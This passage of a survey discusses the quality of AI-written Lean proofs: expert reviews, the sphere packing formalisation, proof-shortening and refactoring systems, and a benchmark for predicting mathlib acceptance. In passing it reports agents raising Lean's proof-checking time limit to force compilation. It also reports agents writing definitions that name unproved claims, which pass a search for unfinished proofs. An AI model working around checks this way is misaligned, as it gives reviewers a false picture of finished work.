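This explanation is plausible, but the requests that went badly were also the hardest. The reviewer made an equally open-ended request for an interface for Krull dimension, and the agent did much better on it. Krull dimension is a far simpler notion than cohomology, so the difficulty of the mathematics probably matters as well as the lack of a clear test.

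After the checklist, a separate process tried to reduce the number of lines while keeping the project compiling. It found redundancy, but a shorter file can still contain the wrong definitions. Ilin and Nugent recommend that experts spend their time on definitions, theorem statements and overall organisation, and leave agents to make narrow repairs that a program can check.

### When raising the time limit did not help

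In one episode from the first stage, a mechanical limit pushed the agent towards better structure. Lean measures the work a proof requires in "heartbeats" and stops checking any proof that needs more than 200,000, unless the author raises the limit. The agent's proofs about cohomology kept exceeding this limit. For several days the agent raised it, at one point to 12.8 million, 64 times the default, but the project still would not compile reliably.

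One of the researchers then told the agent to keep optimising until everything compiled with the default limit. Removing the higher limits broke many proofs, and the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from 3 to 24. The agent recovered by storing results that Lean had been recomputing and by splitting the large proofs into named lemmas. Splitting helps because the limit applies to each lemma separately, and a proof that cites a lemma needs only the lemma's statement.

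Throughout the project, Ilin and Nugent found that when a proof took too long to check, dividing it worked better than allowing it more time. A time limit therefore gives an agent a reason to create lemmas, which a reward for compiling alone does not. But it doesn't ensure that the lemmas are general or well named, and the reviewer still found most of this agent's lemmas too specific to reuse.

The case study covers one theorem and one reviewer, who is also an author of the paper and knew that an agent had written the code and which version came after the review. The study had no human project for comparison, and a talented newcomer's first 5,000 lines might have received a similar review. Ilin and Nugent claim only that acceptance by the kernel is an incomplete test, and they have published both reviews and the agents' logs. Judging whether these faults are typical requires other experts'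 assessments of other projects.

### A list of symptoms and mathlib's own questions

PreCFSG's *Guidelines for AI‑Generated Formal Proofs*, an unsigned page, lists what its author regards as the symptoms of AI-written Lean. One is a "wall of `have`", a long series of inline claims that works forward from the assumptions. The alternative is to start from the goal and reduce it to something simpler. Here are both styles:

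```lean
-- forward
example (x y z : Nat) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) : x < z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
  have hz : z < z + 1 := Nat.lt_add_one z
  have hx : x < z + 1 := Nat.lt_of_le_of_lt hxz hz
  exact hx

-- backward
example (x y z : Nat) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) : x < z + 1 := by
  apply Nat.lt_add_one_of_le
  exact Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
```

By the end of the first proof, the reader has five facts to keep in mind. In the second, `apply` leaves a single goal, x ≤ z. According to the page, goals produced this way are also good candidates for separate lemmas. Its author suspects that AI systems reason forward because ordinary mathematics is written that way.

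The page also lists several tactics nested in one line, single proofs of hundreds or thousands of lines, and new definitions for trivial concepts. The last two match points in the Grothendieck review. The author warns that none of these symptoms is necessarily a fault. Aryal found that about three-quarters of the cuts in mathlib's human-reviewed proofs are used only once, so inline claims aren't always a fault.

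Penalising long proofs, as the page suggests, may not produce useful lemmas as intended. A penalty on each proof's length rewards any split, including one that moves half of an argument into a lemma no other proof could use. SlopCodeBench's erosion score has the same weakness.

Mathlib's review guide arranges its questions roughly from easiest to hardest: style, documentation, location, possible improvements, and how well the contribution fits the library. New reviewers can comment on the first two or three. Questions about the library as a whole usually take several months of experience, and the guide marks the choice of definitions as "very difficult!". The agent's results in the Grothendieck project followed nearly the same order. It fixed file names and documentation and made the improvements somebody pointed out, but it failed on definitions. The later tasks may be harder for everyone,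 which would make the agent's weakness less peculiar to AI.

In some of the guide's examples, the reviewer makes a proof both shorter and clearer. In one, an author had proved that a function was surjective by treating several cases separately. The reviewer asked whether an existing lemma, `Algebra.adjoin_le`, would work instead, and the new proof took three lines. An agent that only shortened the original proof's code would have missed this better argument.

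Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and mathlib maintainer, made a similar criticism of a contribution based on a proof by the AI Aristotle. The contribution was a lemma that a polynomial of lower degree can exceed one of higher degree only on a bounded set. In *sloplib* (Buzzard 2026), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, he objects that the proof spends 30 lines on polynomials when the result should follow from a general fact about functions that grow at different rates. In his view, the contributor had shortened the AI's argument without asking whether it was the right one.

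### Contributions that reach mathlib

Mathlib allows AI tools, but contributors must disclose which tools they used and how, and must understand and vouch for all of the code they submit. In the rules, the maintainers write that as of March 2026, AI-written code was still far below mathlib's standards for generality, integration with the rest of the library, and maintainability. They add that if a contributor has not learned to write Lean by hand, reviewing the code takes more effort than it is worth. This assessment applies to the models of early 2026 and is based on the maintainers' experience, and the rules give no count of accepted and rejected contributions.

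A forum thread from the month before shows what such a review can look like. Marcello Paris (2026), in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, offered the community a list of candidates from a repository of about 28,800 lines, written by a group of agents under his direction. David Loeffler, one of mathlib's reviewers, replied that many of the results duplicated what mathlib already had. He also found that some of the listed theorems had no proofs. The agents had written definitions that name a claim, as in this invented example:

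```lean
def SquaresAreEqual : Prop := ∀ n : Nat, n * n = n
```

Lean accepts the definition even though the claim is false, because giving a claim a name does not assert it. The file also contains no `sorry`, so a search for unfinished proofs would find nothing wrong.

Paris answered that the repository had 981 proved theorems and lemmas. About 190 of the unproved statements were known results for agents to prove later, and about 50 were open hypotheses that other theorems used as assumptions. He agreed that the code was not ready for mathlib and said he had not asked to contribute it. His figures show that the repository was not mostly unproved, but they don't address the complaint about duplicates.

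Johan Commelin, a mathlib maintainer speaking only for himself, said in the same thread that such code is too easy to generate for people to be obliged to review it. AI systems produce code that looks useful and polished, so he thinks its appearance is poor evidence that it is either. He wants mathlib to consider such code only after other projects rely on it. Paris replied that clearer criteria might let a program do part of the assessment. The MathlibPR benchmark tests whether language models can make these decisions.

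### The sphere packing project

The largest dispute of this kind began with a proof that everyone accepts, Maryna Viazovska's 2016 proof of how densely equal balls can fill eight-dimensional space. She and Sidharth Hariharan started a project in 2024 to formalise it in Lean. In early 2026 Gauss, an AI system made by the company Math, Inc., finished the formalisation in five days, building on the team's blueprint (a detailed plan of the argument) and about 20,000 lines of their code.

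Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that Gauss's work brought the project to 80,000 lines, and that a further pass cut it to 60,000. They found it harder to clean up the code than to prove the results. Gauss often repeated the same local pattern where a human would have extracted a lemma. It also added many small definitions that had few or no lemmas about them, and a human would have written most of these definitions inline. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of theorems in mathlib. One co-author works for Math, Inc., the company that used Gauss to finish the project, so the criticism does not come only from the people who started it.

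Chris Birkbeck asked Codex to list the new definitions, and it found 161. He reported this in the thread *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), giving examples such as `rightHalfPlane`, the set of complex numbers with positive real part. Buzzard replied that the only way to prove anything about such a definition is to unfold it, so it makes the user's life worse, though it may help to organise the file. Birkbeck found one definition with a small interface, `cuspWidth`, but mathlib already had a more general version. The Grothendieck reviewer found the same faults in a different area of mathematics and in code from a different system.

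*The Sphere Packing Project*, a post on the Lean community's blog, gives the project maintainers' account. They checked that Gauss had not altered any definitions, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that it did not use tricks involving Lean's programming features. They call the code's scale, sophistication and quality impressive, but they did not merge it immediately because it fell short of their standards, which they describe as less strict than mathlib's. They asked the community to help refactor and generalise it.

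Avigad (2026) points out in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. The participants made that effort because they wanted to understand the result better and to build libraries that later work could use. A proof that Lean accepts but nobody can build on does little for either goal.

Other complaints are about Math, Inc.'s conduct and would be just as fair if its code had been perfect. The company had been sending contributions, then went silent for more than two months and came back with a finished proof. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had planned to use part of the work for a student's thesis. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said the company had not fully considered the consequences.

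Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional case, for which Poiroux says it was given only Viazovska's paper. Scientific American puts this proof at about 120,000 lines, while EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* gives over 200,000. The larger figure may include the eight-dimensional proof, whose 60,000 lines would bring the total to 180,000. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) says that Gauss itself reduced the code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. This 60% cut removed a great deal of redundancy, but the remaining lines could still have the faults that Hariharan and colleagues describe.

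### Would a badly built library fail?

Buzzard needs a large amount of theory about elliptic curves to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and the work is slow. A few weeks before the sphere packing announcement, he imagined AI systems writing that theory in a copy of mathlib, with needless definitions and proofs ten times too long, while other AI systems kept it working. He asked the more general question of how such a library would collapse, if it did, and admitted that he had no coherent argument against the idea.

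Several people answered that the library would take too much compute to compile. Joseph Myers suspected that the factor of ten would apply at every level, because unnecessary lemmas would be built on other unnecessary lemmas. With n levels, the library would be 10ⁿ times too long, or a thousand times with three. Bloat multiplies like this when agents copy the lower levels in slightly different versions, but it grows much more slowly if they call what is already there.

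Rémy Degenne noted that AI systems were proving theorems about objects that mathlib's contributors had defined with care, and he wondered how much of that ability would remain if AI systems had written the definitions carelessly. The Grothendieck project offers some evidence. Its proofs that used only mathlib's objects were much cleaner than its proofs about objects the agent had defined itself. But the agent was still able to finish the theorem using its own poor definitions, at least at that scale.

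Alex Kontorovich was more optimistic. He listed the steps people take when formalising something, from choosing definitions to generalising and refactoring, and asked which of them AI could not eventually learn. One agent might write the proofs, another shorten them and a third improve the structure. Michael Rothgang doubted that this would be quick, because in his field, differential geometry, finding the right definitions is the hardest part.

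A different defence is that agents do not need a tidy library because they can search through thousands of overlapping lemmas for the one they need, whereas a person has to browse and remember. Ilin and Nugent accept this for a repository that agents mainly search, but not for a library like mathlib, whose users need a smaller and more carefully chosen set of theorems. Birkbeck made the same point in a joke about Gauss's definitions, saying that an AI may not mind unfolding things all the time.

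*Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, reproduces rules that Kim Morrison and Commelin had already drafted for such a repository, called "merely-true". Contributors could add anything that compiled without `sorry` or new axioms, with no review, and would be encouraged to refactor one another's work. After each major update to Lean, all files that no longer compiled would be deleted, and agents would be left to repair and restore them.

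The blog post proposes accepting a change only if it improves a combined score for length, style warnings, compile time and the sum of the squared lengths of the proofs. Squaring the lengths favours splitting proofs. One proof of 100 tokens contributes 10,000, while two of 50 contribute 5,000 in total. As with PreCFSG's penalty, an arbitrary split would score as well as a good one. The post predicts that the best library by this score would look strange.

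Agents do not always reuse what they find when they search. In RepoReuse, agents opened nearly all of the relevant functions they had written earlier and still rewrote some of them. Paris's agents duplicated results in mathlib, which is far better organised than an unreviewed repository would be.

Some of the reviewers' complaints concern Lean itself, not the human reader. If a `def` hides a mathlib notion, `simp` fails for an agent just as it does for a person. The same goes for duplicate definitions whose instances don't match. An agent can get around both problems by unfolding the definitions, but that takes extra computing in each new proof. Archives such as Lean Pool, where agents repair millions of lines after each mathlib update, could show how much extra computing this adds up to. The Grothendieck project can't show this because it ended with a single theorem.

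Myers had described another possible loss in *Discussion* (2025), an earlier thread that Buzzard started. An AI might write a thousand proofs on top of awkward definitions, and even clean up each one, without ever complaining that the definitions were inconvenient. People often find better definitions because the old ones annoy them. An agent could in principle look for signs of an awkward definition, for example by counting how often its proofs unfold it, but the Grothendieck agent unfolded definitions so often without changing course that it evidently needed somebody to point out the problem.

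None of this matters much to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. Morrison suggested that AI-generated projects put their main statement in a separate file that depends only on mathlib. A reviewer could then read only that file and let the kernel check the proof, however long and ugly. This works when mathlib already has the definitions the statement needs, as it did for Grothendieck's theorem. It would not help with much of the mathematics Buzzard wants to reach, because that mathematics cannot yet be stated in mathlib.

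## Experiments that rewrite finished proofs

Once a proof compiles, a program can rewrite it repeatedly. Lean rejects every version that no longer proves the theorem, so a bad attempt wastes only computing time. The hard part is choosing the best valid version. Most systems pick the shortest. Proof-Refactor, by Fu and colleagues, looks for good helper lemmas instead.

### Training a model to shorten proofs

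ImProver (Ahuja, Avigad and others, 2024) was an early system for rewriting finished proofs. It gave GPT-4o a proof with the remaining goals written between the steps, and asked for a version that scored better on the user's chosen objective. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method can shorten human-written proofs but has little effect on the much longer ones that provers trained with reinforcement learning produce. One of those provers, Seed-Prover, wrote 4,357 lines of Lean for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 16 times the length of the informal proof.

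Gu and colleagues trained a small language model only to shorten proofs, starting with 145,000 generated proofs. In each round of training, the model wrote four new versions of every proof and Lean discarded the invalid ones. The model then learned from the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter than the version it started from. A variant used reinforcement learning, with the fraction of the proof removed as the reward. It did better with a single attempt, but its attempts were too similar to one another, and it did worse with 32.

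To shorten a new proof, ProofOptimizer first deletes tactics that have no effect. The model then writes many candidates, and the system keeps the shortest valid one and repeats the process from there. On 194 proofs from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, the average length fell from 334 tokens to 75. On 75 proofs from PutnamBench, a benchmark of undergraduate competition problems, it fell from 1,468 to 811. These results took eight rounds and 2,432 candidates per proof. The token count ignores comments and does not penalise long names, so making names cryptic would not lower it.

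Some of the deleted text was of no use to a reader. In Putnam 1990 A1, the task is to prove that a certain sequence has the formula n! + 2ⁿ. The generated proof contained three nested statements of the formula, first for every n, then for a single n, then for every n again. Only the innermost statement was needed. ProofOptimizer cut the proof from 320 tokens to 34, leaving an induction with three starting cases and one general step.

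### What shorter proofs are good for

Shorter proofs often check faster. Gu and colleagues found that 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs ran more than 10% faster after shortening, and 22 of those ran more than 50% faster.

A few proofs became much slower to check. One had to rule out all but a few pairs of whole numbers m and n up to 71. The original first ran a quick arithmetic check on each value of m, which settled 69 of the 71 cases without looking at n. ProofOptimizer deleted the check, so Lean had to go through the values of n in those cases too. When Gu and colleagues kept the candidates that needed the fewest heartbeats (Lean's unit of checking work) rather than the shortest ones, the short but slow proofs disappeared from the miniF2F results, and the proofs were still 81% shorter on average.

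Short proofs may also be better training data. In an experiment they call preliminary, Gu and colleagues trained the same base model on two versions of one set of proofs, one averaging 147 tokens per proof and the other 85. The model trained on the shorter version scored about 2% better on miniF2F, a small difference. If the result holds up, it gives prover developers a reason to shorten even proofs that nobody will read.

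One reason Gu and colleagues give for shortening generated proofs is that long ones are hard for people to understand. Their experiments measure length, checking time and usefulness as training data, but not whether people understand the shorter versions better.

### Trading length against speed and compatibility

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, treat length, compile time and compatibility with different Lean versions as separate goals. Their system uses a bank of 9,237 rewriting strategies, which a language model distilled from 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs. One strategy applies to proofs that establish each matrix entry in a separate claim. It replaces these near-identical claims with a single command that goes through all the entries and simplifies each, which removes the repetition and shortens the proof.

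Each strategy comes with a record of how much compile time it usually saves and which Lean versions accept its examples. A general-purpose model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, receives the strategies that match the proof, plans a series of changes and makes them one at a time. To favour faster compilation, the system ranks the matching strategies by the time they save. To target one version of Lean, it leaves out strategies that failed in that version.

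Lu and colleagues compared their proofs with the ones Gu and colleagues had released. These are averages over the proofs in each benchmark, and a negative change in compile time means faster checking:

| | ProofOptimizer | Lean Refactor, aiming for length | Lean Refactor, aiming for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens removed, miniF2F | 87.9% | 88.4% | – |
| Tokens removed, PutnamBench | 57.2% | 70.4% | – |
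| Change in compile time, miniF2F | +13% | +104% | −30% |
| Change in compile time, PutnamBench | −21% | −37% | −43% |

The comparison does not isolate the value of the strategies, because Lean Refactor also uses a much more capable model. Without the bank of strategies, Lean Refactor still removed 62% of the tokens on PutnamBench.

Although the average change in time was +104%, the same proofs saved an average of 1.5 seconds each. This is possible because an average of percentage changes gives quick proofs as much weight as slow ones. Suppose nine proofs go from 10 seconds to 5, and a tenth goes from half a second to 10. The total time falls from 90.5 seconds to 55, but the average change is +145%.

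One of Lu and colleagues' examples shows how a proof can become both shorter and slower. Four natural numbers satisfy ab + a + b = 524, bc + b + c = 146 and cd + c + d = 104, and their product is 8!. The task is to prove that a − d = 10. The short proof is essentially this:

```lean
norm_num [Nat.factorial] at h0
have : b ≤ 525 := by nlinarith
interval_cases b <;> simp_all <;> nlinarith
```

The last line of the short proof tries every value of b up to 525 and runs two powerful search tactics on each. A reader can tell that it tries every b, but not why only one value works. The longer proof takes more than 130 lines and compiles over 20 times faster. It adds 1 to both sides of each equation to get (a + 1)(b + 1) = 525, (b + 1)(c + 1) = 147 and (c + 1)(d + 1) = 105. Since b + 1 divides both 525 and 147, it must divide 21, which leaves only a few cases.

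Lean Refactor removed less from human-written proofs, cutting 20% to 34% of the tokens in four research projects. When it aimed only for length, total heartbeats fell in all four projects, but a few proofs became so much slower that the average percentage change per proof was an increase of 14% in one project and 22% in another. When it aimed for speed, the average change was a reduction of 3% to 11% in all four.

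Lu and colleagues also took proofs written for Lean 4.19 and counted how many still compiled under version 4.29 without any changes:

| | Original proofs | ProofOptimizer | Lean Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (194 proofs) | 140 | 161 | 166 |
| PutnamBench (75 proofs) | 52 | 42 | 43 |

Shortening proofs helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other. A short proof has fewer lines that an update can break, but it may depend more on broad automation, whose behaviour also changes between versions. Lu and colleagues conclude only that the effect depends on the collection of proofs. A shorter proof is therefore not necessarily easier to maintain.

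Lu and colleagues are more confident about readability. The rewritten proofs used fewer outside lemmas in 42% to 67% of cases, depending on the benchmark. From this, without asking any readers, Lu and colleagues infer that the proofs are logically simpler and significantly more readable. A lower lemma count does not establish either claim. Replacing three named lemmas with a call to `simp_all` can lower the count while hiding which facts matter, and a named lemma often shows the reader why a step holds.

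### A contest with one combined score

Lean Refactor Arena, a competition at a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, combined the three goals into one score for 60 proofs. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, describe the system that won the track for open-source models. The score for each proof is

S = (L + H + C)/3

Here L is the percentage of tokens removed, H is the percentage of heartbeats saved, and C is the percentage of the required Lean versions that accept the proof. A proof that works on every version and is otherwise unchanged scores about 33.

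The winning system ran a Qwen model inside OpenAI's Codex tool for almost 48 hours on four GPUs and averaged 82.07. Sixteen kinds of mechanical clean-up then improved 28 proofs, but raised the average only to 82.18. Since every final proof compiled on all its required versions, C was always 100, and L and H must have averaged about 73%.

Milikic and colleagues told the agent to look for an existing lemma that could replace a whole block of reasoning, which mathlib's reviewers also ask for. But they also told it not to add any top-level helpers, so it could prove a repeated fact once inside a proof but could not create a lemma for other proofs to use. Several of the clean-up steps also try to delete local claims or write them out in place. These choices make sense in a contest that scores each proof separately, but a library needs nearly the opposite. Neither the score nor the paper measures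 readability.

### Rewarding subproofs instead of short proofs

An objective can also reward structure directly. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on three objectives: fewer tactics, fewer named lemmas from outside the proof, and more independent subproofs, which they call modularity. The modularity score counts intermediate claims that a proof establishes and then uses. To prevent cheating, it excludes claims that are unused, restate the goal, or take only a step or two to prove.

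An example in the paper shows why this is difficult. The theorem compares two systems of logic, KD and KDB, and says that KDB proves everything KD does. The original proof applies a library lemma, which says that this holds whenever the axioms of one system are among those of the other. In outline, with shortened names, the rewriting looks like this:

```lean
-- original
weaker_of_subset (by intro; aesop)

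-- rewritten for modularity
have h1 : axioms KD ⊆ axioms KDB → KD ≤ KDB := by
  ...   -- applies weaker_of_subset
have h2 : axioms KD ⊆ axioms KDB := by
  ...   -- checks the axioms
exact h1 h2
```

The claim `h1` is the library's lemma restricted to two systems, so a mathlib reviewer would probably prefer the original lemma. `h1` is also the theorem with a condition attached, so the filter against restated goals appears to exclude it, but the paper's diagram of a nearly identical proof counts both claims.

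A more basic problem is that all these subproofs are inline claims, which no other proof can use. Asher and Pellegrino's census found that AI-generated libraries already have several times as many inline claims per theorem as human-written ones. A model that optimizes this objective would widen that gap.

The changes were small. On theorems from research projects, the best versions of the ImProver 2 model removed an average of 0.33 tactics and 0.21 named lemmas per theorem and added 0.14 subproofs. GPT-5, given the same supporting information, did better on all three measures. In mathlib's own proofs, ImProver 2 removed only about one tactic for every 60 theorems.

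Ahuja and colleagues call these objectives proxies and say that they did not study what maintainers prefer. They also point out that a proof using `simp` may rely on many facts that don't appear in its text. This undermines Lu and colleagues' inference that proofs with fewer dependencies are more readable.

### Short and clear, or short and opaque

One of Gu and colleagues' examples is simple enough to compare in full. The problem gives three linear equations in a, b and c and asks for a proof that abc = −56. The generated proof has 214 tokens. Below is ProofOptimizer's version, followed by one that keeps a little more of the argument:

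```lean
-- ProofOptimizer's version, 11 tokens
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith

-- a slightly longer version, 36 tokens
have ha : a = -4 := by linarith
have hb : b = 2 := by linarith
have hc : c = 7 := by linarith
norm_num [ha, hb, hc]
```

The tactic `linarith` proves claims that follow from known equations and inequalities by adding and scaling them. `nlinarith` also tries multiplying them together. The first version states that a is −4 but doesn't show the rest of the reasoning. The second version solves the equations and multiplies the answers, as a person would. A system that minimises tokens would reject the second version, even though it is only a sixth of the original length.

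In *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) describes the style of the second version in general terms, as a proof with few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm with a precise scope. Macbeth took competition proofs from papers about AI provers and rewrote them by hand. Much of the original text was irrelevant, apparently because the models did not account for how much `linarith` and `simp` could do in a single call. One of the rewritten proofs shows that y² is at most 517, concludes that y lies between −22 and 22, and checks each case. This is also brute force, but the reader can see which cases the proof checks and why they are enough.

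Another example is a 1983 Olympiad problem about a triangle. If its sides are x, y and z, the task is to prove that

x²y(x − y) + y²z(y − z) + z²x(z − x) ≥ 0

Macbeth's explanation is to write down a longer expression that is clearly not negative, then expand it and halve it. In Lean, the argument could look like this:

```lean
example (x y z : ℝ) (h1 : z < x + y) (h2 : y < x + z) (h3 : x < y + z) :
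    0 ≤ x^2*y*(x-y) + y^2*z*(y-z) + z^2*x*(z-x) := by
  have h4 : 0 < x + y - z := by linarith
  have h5 : 0 < z + x - y := by linarith
  have h6 : 0 < y + z - x := by linarith
  have h7 : 0 ≤ (x+y-z)*(z+x-y)*(z-x)^2 + (y+z-x)*(x+y-z)*(x-y)^2
      + (z+x-y)*(y+z-x)*(y-z)^2 := by positivity
  linarith
```

The first three claims are that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The tactic `positivity` then proves `h7` from the signs of its factors, and the last line does the expanding and halving. The idea of the proof is the expression in `h7`, which any reader can see.

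Gu and colleagues discuss a generated proof of the same problem. It gives `nlinarith` a long list of facts to multiply together. ProofOptimizer removed most of the list, and the proof ran 4.7 times faster, but the reader still has to guess which combination of facts `nlinarith` found.

Macbeth says that this style is hard for people to write but easy to read, and wonders why AI systems rarely use it. One possible reason is that it is rare in their training data. The tactic `polyrith`, which finds certain algebraic proofs, replaces itself with its result, so its name does not appear in finished files. The examples make a good case for the style, but Macbeth chose them to illustrate the point and did not test them on readers. Someone who does not know what `positivity` does might prefer a longer proof.

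Length is also a poor measure of how much a reader has to remember at once. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) aims to reduce that amount. It cites a 2015 paper in which Pąk showed that improving legibility by keeping facts close to the steps that use them is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the best arrangement.

### How Proof-Refactor designs helpers

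Fu and colleagues' scoring rules divide tactics much as Macbeth does, with `positivity` on the acceptable side and large calls to `nlinarith` on the suspect one. But their system concentrates on the lemmas around a proof, not the tactics inside it. It works in four phases:

1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the proof and suggests fragments to move out. A custom Lean tactic turns each fragment into a temporary theorem with only the variables that the fragment uses.
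2. **Helper design.** The agent groups similar fragments, searches mathlib for related results and asks the language model to propose more general statements. At this stage, one lemma could replace the two mirror-image ones about s ∩ t.
3. **Proving.** The agent proves the helpers, using the original fragments as a guide.
4. **Repair.** The agent rewrites the main proof to call the helpers and deletes the temporary theorems.

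Each phase is a separate Claude Code session that uses Claude Opus 4.6 and receives only the Lean file from the previous phase. Gemini 3.1 Pro makes the suggestions in the first two phases. Fu and colleagues separate the phases because an agent busy with error messages may design poor lemmas.

The main difference from mechanical extraction is that the lemma's statement is chosen before it is proved. The statement of an extracted fragment contains whatever happened to be true at that point in one proof. A person looking for a reusable lemma would ask which of those details the argument needs.

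### Putnam 1968 B6 in three versions

Fu and colleagues' main example is about compact sets of rational numbers. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of them are enough to cover it. The problem asks for a proof that there is no sequence of compact sets K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on such that every compact set of rationals fits inside one of them. The argument is short:

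1. Suppose there is such a sequence.
2. For each n, choose a rational number qₙ that is within 1/(n + 1) of 0 but not in Kₙ. This is possible because a compact set of rationals always misses some points in any interval.
3. Let S contain 0 and all the numbers qₙ. Since these numbers converge to 0, S is compact.
4. By assumption, S fits inside some Kₙ. But S contains qₙ, and Kₙ does not.

Most of the generated proof's 86 lines are for the third step, which proves directly from the definition that S is compact. The proof finds an open set around 0, shows that this set contains all but finitely many of the qₙ, and picks one more open set for each of the others.

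The baseline is Claude Code with an existing set of instructions for refactoring Lean. It moved this whole block into a lemma and left the contents almost unchanged, which gave 84 lines. Proof-Refactor produced 52 lines and two lemmas. These are simplified statements of the baseline's lemma and Proof-Refactor's second one:

```lean
-- baseline
lemma isCompact_zero_union_range (q : ℕ → ℚ)
    (h : ∀ n, dist (q n) 0 < 1 / (n + 1)) :
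    IsCompact ({0} ∪ Set.range q)

-- Proof-Refactor
lemma tendsto_of_mem_ball_one_div_succ [PseudoMetricSpace α]
    (x : α) (q : ℕ → α) (h : ∀ n, dist (q n) x < 1 / (n + 1)) :
    Tendsto q atTop (nhds x)
```

The baseline's lemma applies only to rational numbers that approach 0, and its conclusion is exactly what this one proof needs. Proof-Refactor's lemma shows that, for any point x in any space with a notion of distance, a sequence whose nth term is within 1/(n + 1) of x converges to x.

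Mathlib already has a theorem, `isCompact_insert_range`, which shows that a convergent sequence together with its limit forms a compact set. The theorem requires convergence in the form `Tendsto q atTop (nhds x)`, but the generated proof had only a bound on distances. The new convergence lemma converts the bound to that form, so one call to the mathlib theorem replaces the long open-set construction.

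The example also shows that shortening and restructuring a proof can lead to the same change. A system that minimised tokens would shorten the proof a great deal by finding `isCompact_insert_range`. But it would have no reason to make the convergence argument a separate lemma, since this proof uses it only once and a lemma header adds tokens.

Neither of Proof-Refactor's lemmas is clearly ready for mathlib. One bounds a distance by 1/(n + 1), and a reviewer might ask why it uses that particular bound when any bound that shrinks to zero would do. The other says that every nonempty open set of rationals contains a point outside a given compact set. Its proof only unpacks a result that mathlib already has, so the lemma is shallow in Ousterhout's sense.

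A second example in the paper's appendix is less impressive. Putnam 1971 A2 asks for all polynomials P with P(0) = 0 and P(x² + 1) = P(x)² + 1. The proof uses the sequence 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, ..., where each term is the square of the previous one plus 1. Proof-Refactor extracted four lemmas, but three concern only sequences that follow this rule. Those three make the main proof easier to follow, but hardly anyone will need them again. The baseline kept everything in one proof and added comments explaining the stages. Like Proof-Refactor, it also replaced a long block with a library call.

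### Scores, word counts and a puzzling table

Fu and colleagues had a language model score both sets of refactored proofs from 1 to 5 on structure, the quality of lemma statements, tactics, reuse and readability. They also counted the words in each file:

| | Baseline's score | Proof-Refactor's score | Words removed by baseline | Words removed by Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 PutnamBench proofs | 3.75 | 4.19 | 4.0% | 6.5% |
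| 12 Putnam 2025 proofs | 3.96 | 4.27 | 8.3% | 4.5% |

Proof-Refactor scored higher than the baseline on both sets. It removed more words than the baseline on one set and fewer on the other, so the scores reflect more than length. The largest gain, from 3.46 to 4.14 on PutnamBench, was in the quality of lemma statements, which the design phase is meant to improve.

That match is also a reason for caution. The rules reward general, natural-looking lemmas, which Proof-Refactor's instructions also call for. A model that judges by those rules may reward a proof for looking well designed, even if nobody finds it easier to use. In a small human review, the reviewers and the model picked the same winner for three-quarters of the theorems.

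Fu and colleagues also tested a version of the pipeline without Gemini, on the Putnam 2025 proofs and 48 of the PutnamBench ones. They say that these results measure improvement over the original generated proofs:

| | Full pipeline | Without Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | +0.31 | −0.55 |
| Proofs that got better | 39.1% | 30.4% |
| Proofs that got worse | 52.2% | 69.6% |

The full pipeline made more proofs worse than better, but its average change was positive because the gains were much larger than the losses. For example, if each loss were 0.3 points, the gains would have to average about 1.2 points. Going by these results, someone who ran Proof-Refactor on a single proof would more often than not be better off keeping the original.

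But the table has other problems. The two sets contain 60 proofs, whereas the percentages fit a total of 23 or 46. The full pipeline's gains on the five separate qualities are identical to its gains over the baseline on all 96 PutnamBench proofs, so they are probably not improvements over the originals. They also average 0.44, not 0.31. So it is unclear what the 52.2% compares, and the paper gives no other scores for the original proofs. The evidence that Proof-Refactor beats the baseline is much better than the evidence that it improves the original proofs.

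Fu and colleagues attribute the large drop without Gemini to losing the separation between designing lemmas and working with Lean. But removing Gemini also takes away a second model's knowledge, so the drop doesn't establish their explanation either. Giving the design work to a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 would show which of the two matters.

Every test file contained one competition problem and depended only on mathlib. Proof-Refactor could add lemmas to the file, but it could not change existing definitions, move results between files or replace a lemma that another file used. The Grothendieck agent did worst on these tasks, and its separate pass to reduce the number of lines did not help with them. The single-file tests also did not check the claim that the new lemmas are reusable, because no second theorem needed them. A direct test would give a prover several related problems in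 turn and count how often it used lemmas extracted from the earlier ones.

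## Whether a language model can judge quality as reviewers do

Expert reviewers are scarce. *MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a backlog of roughly 300 contributions to mathlib and a typical wait of about two weeks. A model that judged code as reviewers do could help sort this queue, and developers could use its judgments as a reward in training.

### Predicting what mathlib accepted

Xie and colleagues' benchmark, MathlibPR, contains 15,895 versions of code from 12,063 pull requests. Every version compiles. Mathlib accepted 11,409 of them. Another 3,687 are early versions of contributions that mathlib accepted after changes, and the remaining 799 come from pull requests that it never accepted.

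A model has to call each version ready, not ready or uncertain, and give it a score between 0 and 1. It also assesses eight qualities, including naming, documentation, fit with the library's interfaces and overlap with existing results. It never sees the reviewers' comments. The evidence comes in three stages:

1. The model gets the changes, the files around them, and short digests of mathlib's rules on naming, style and documentation.
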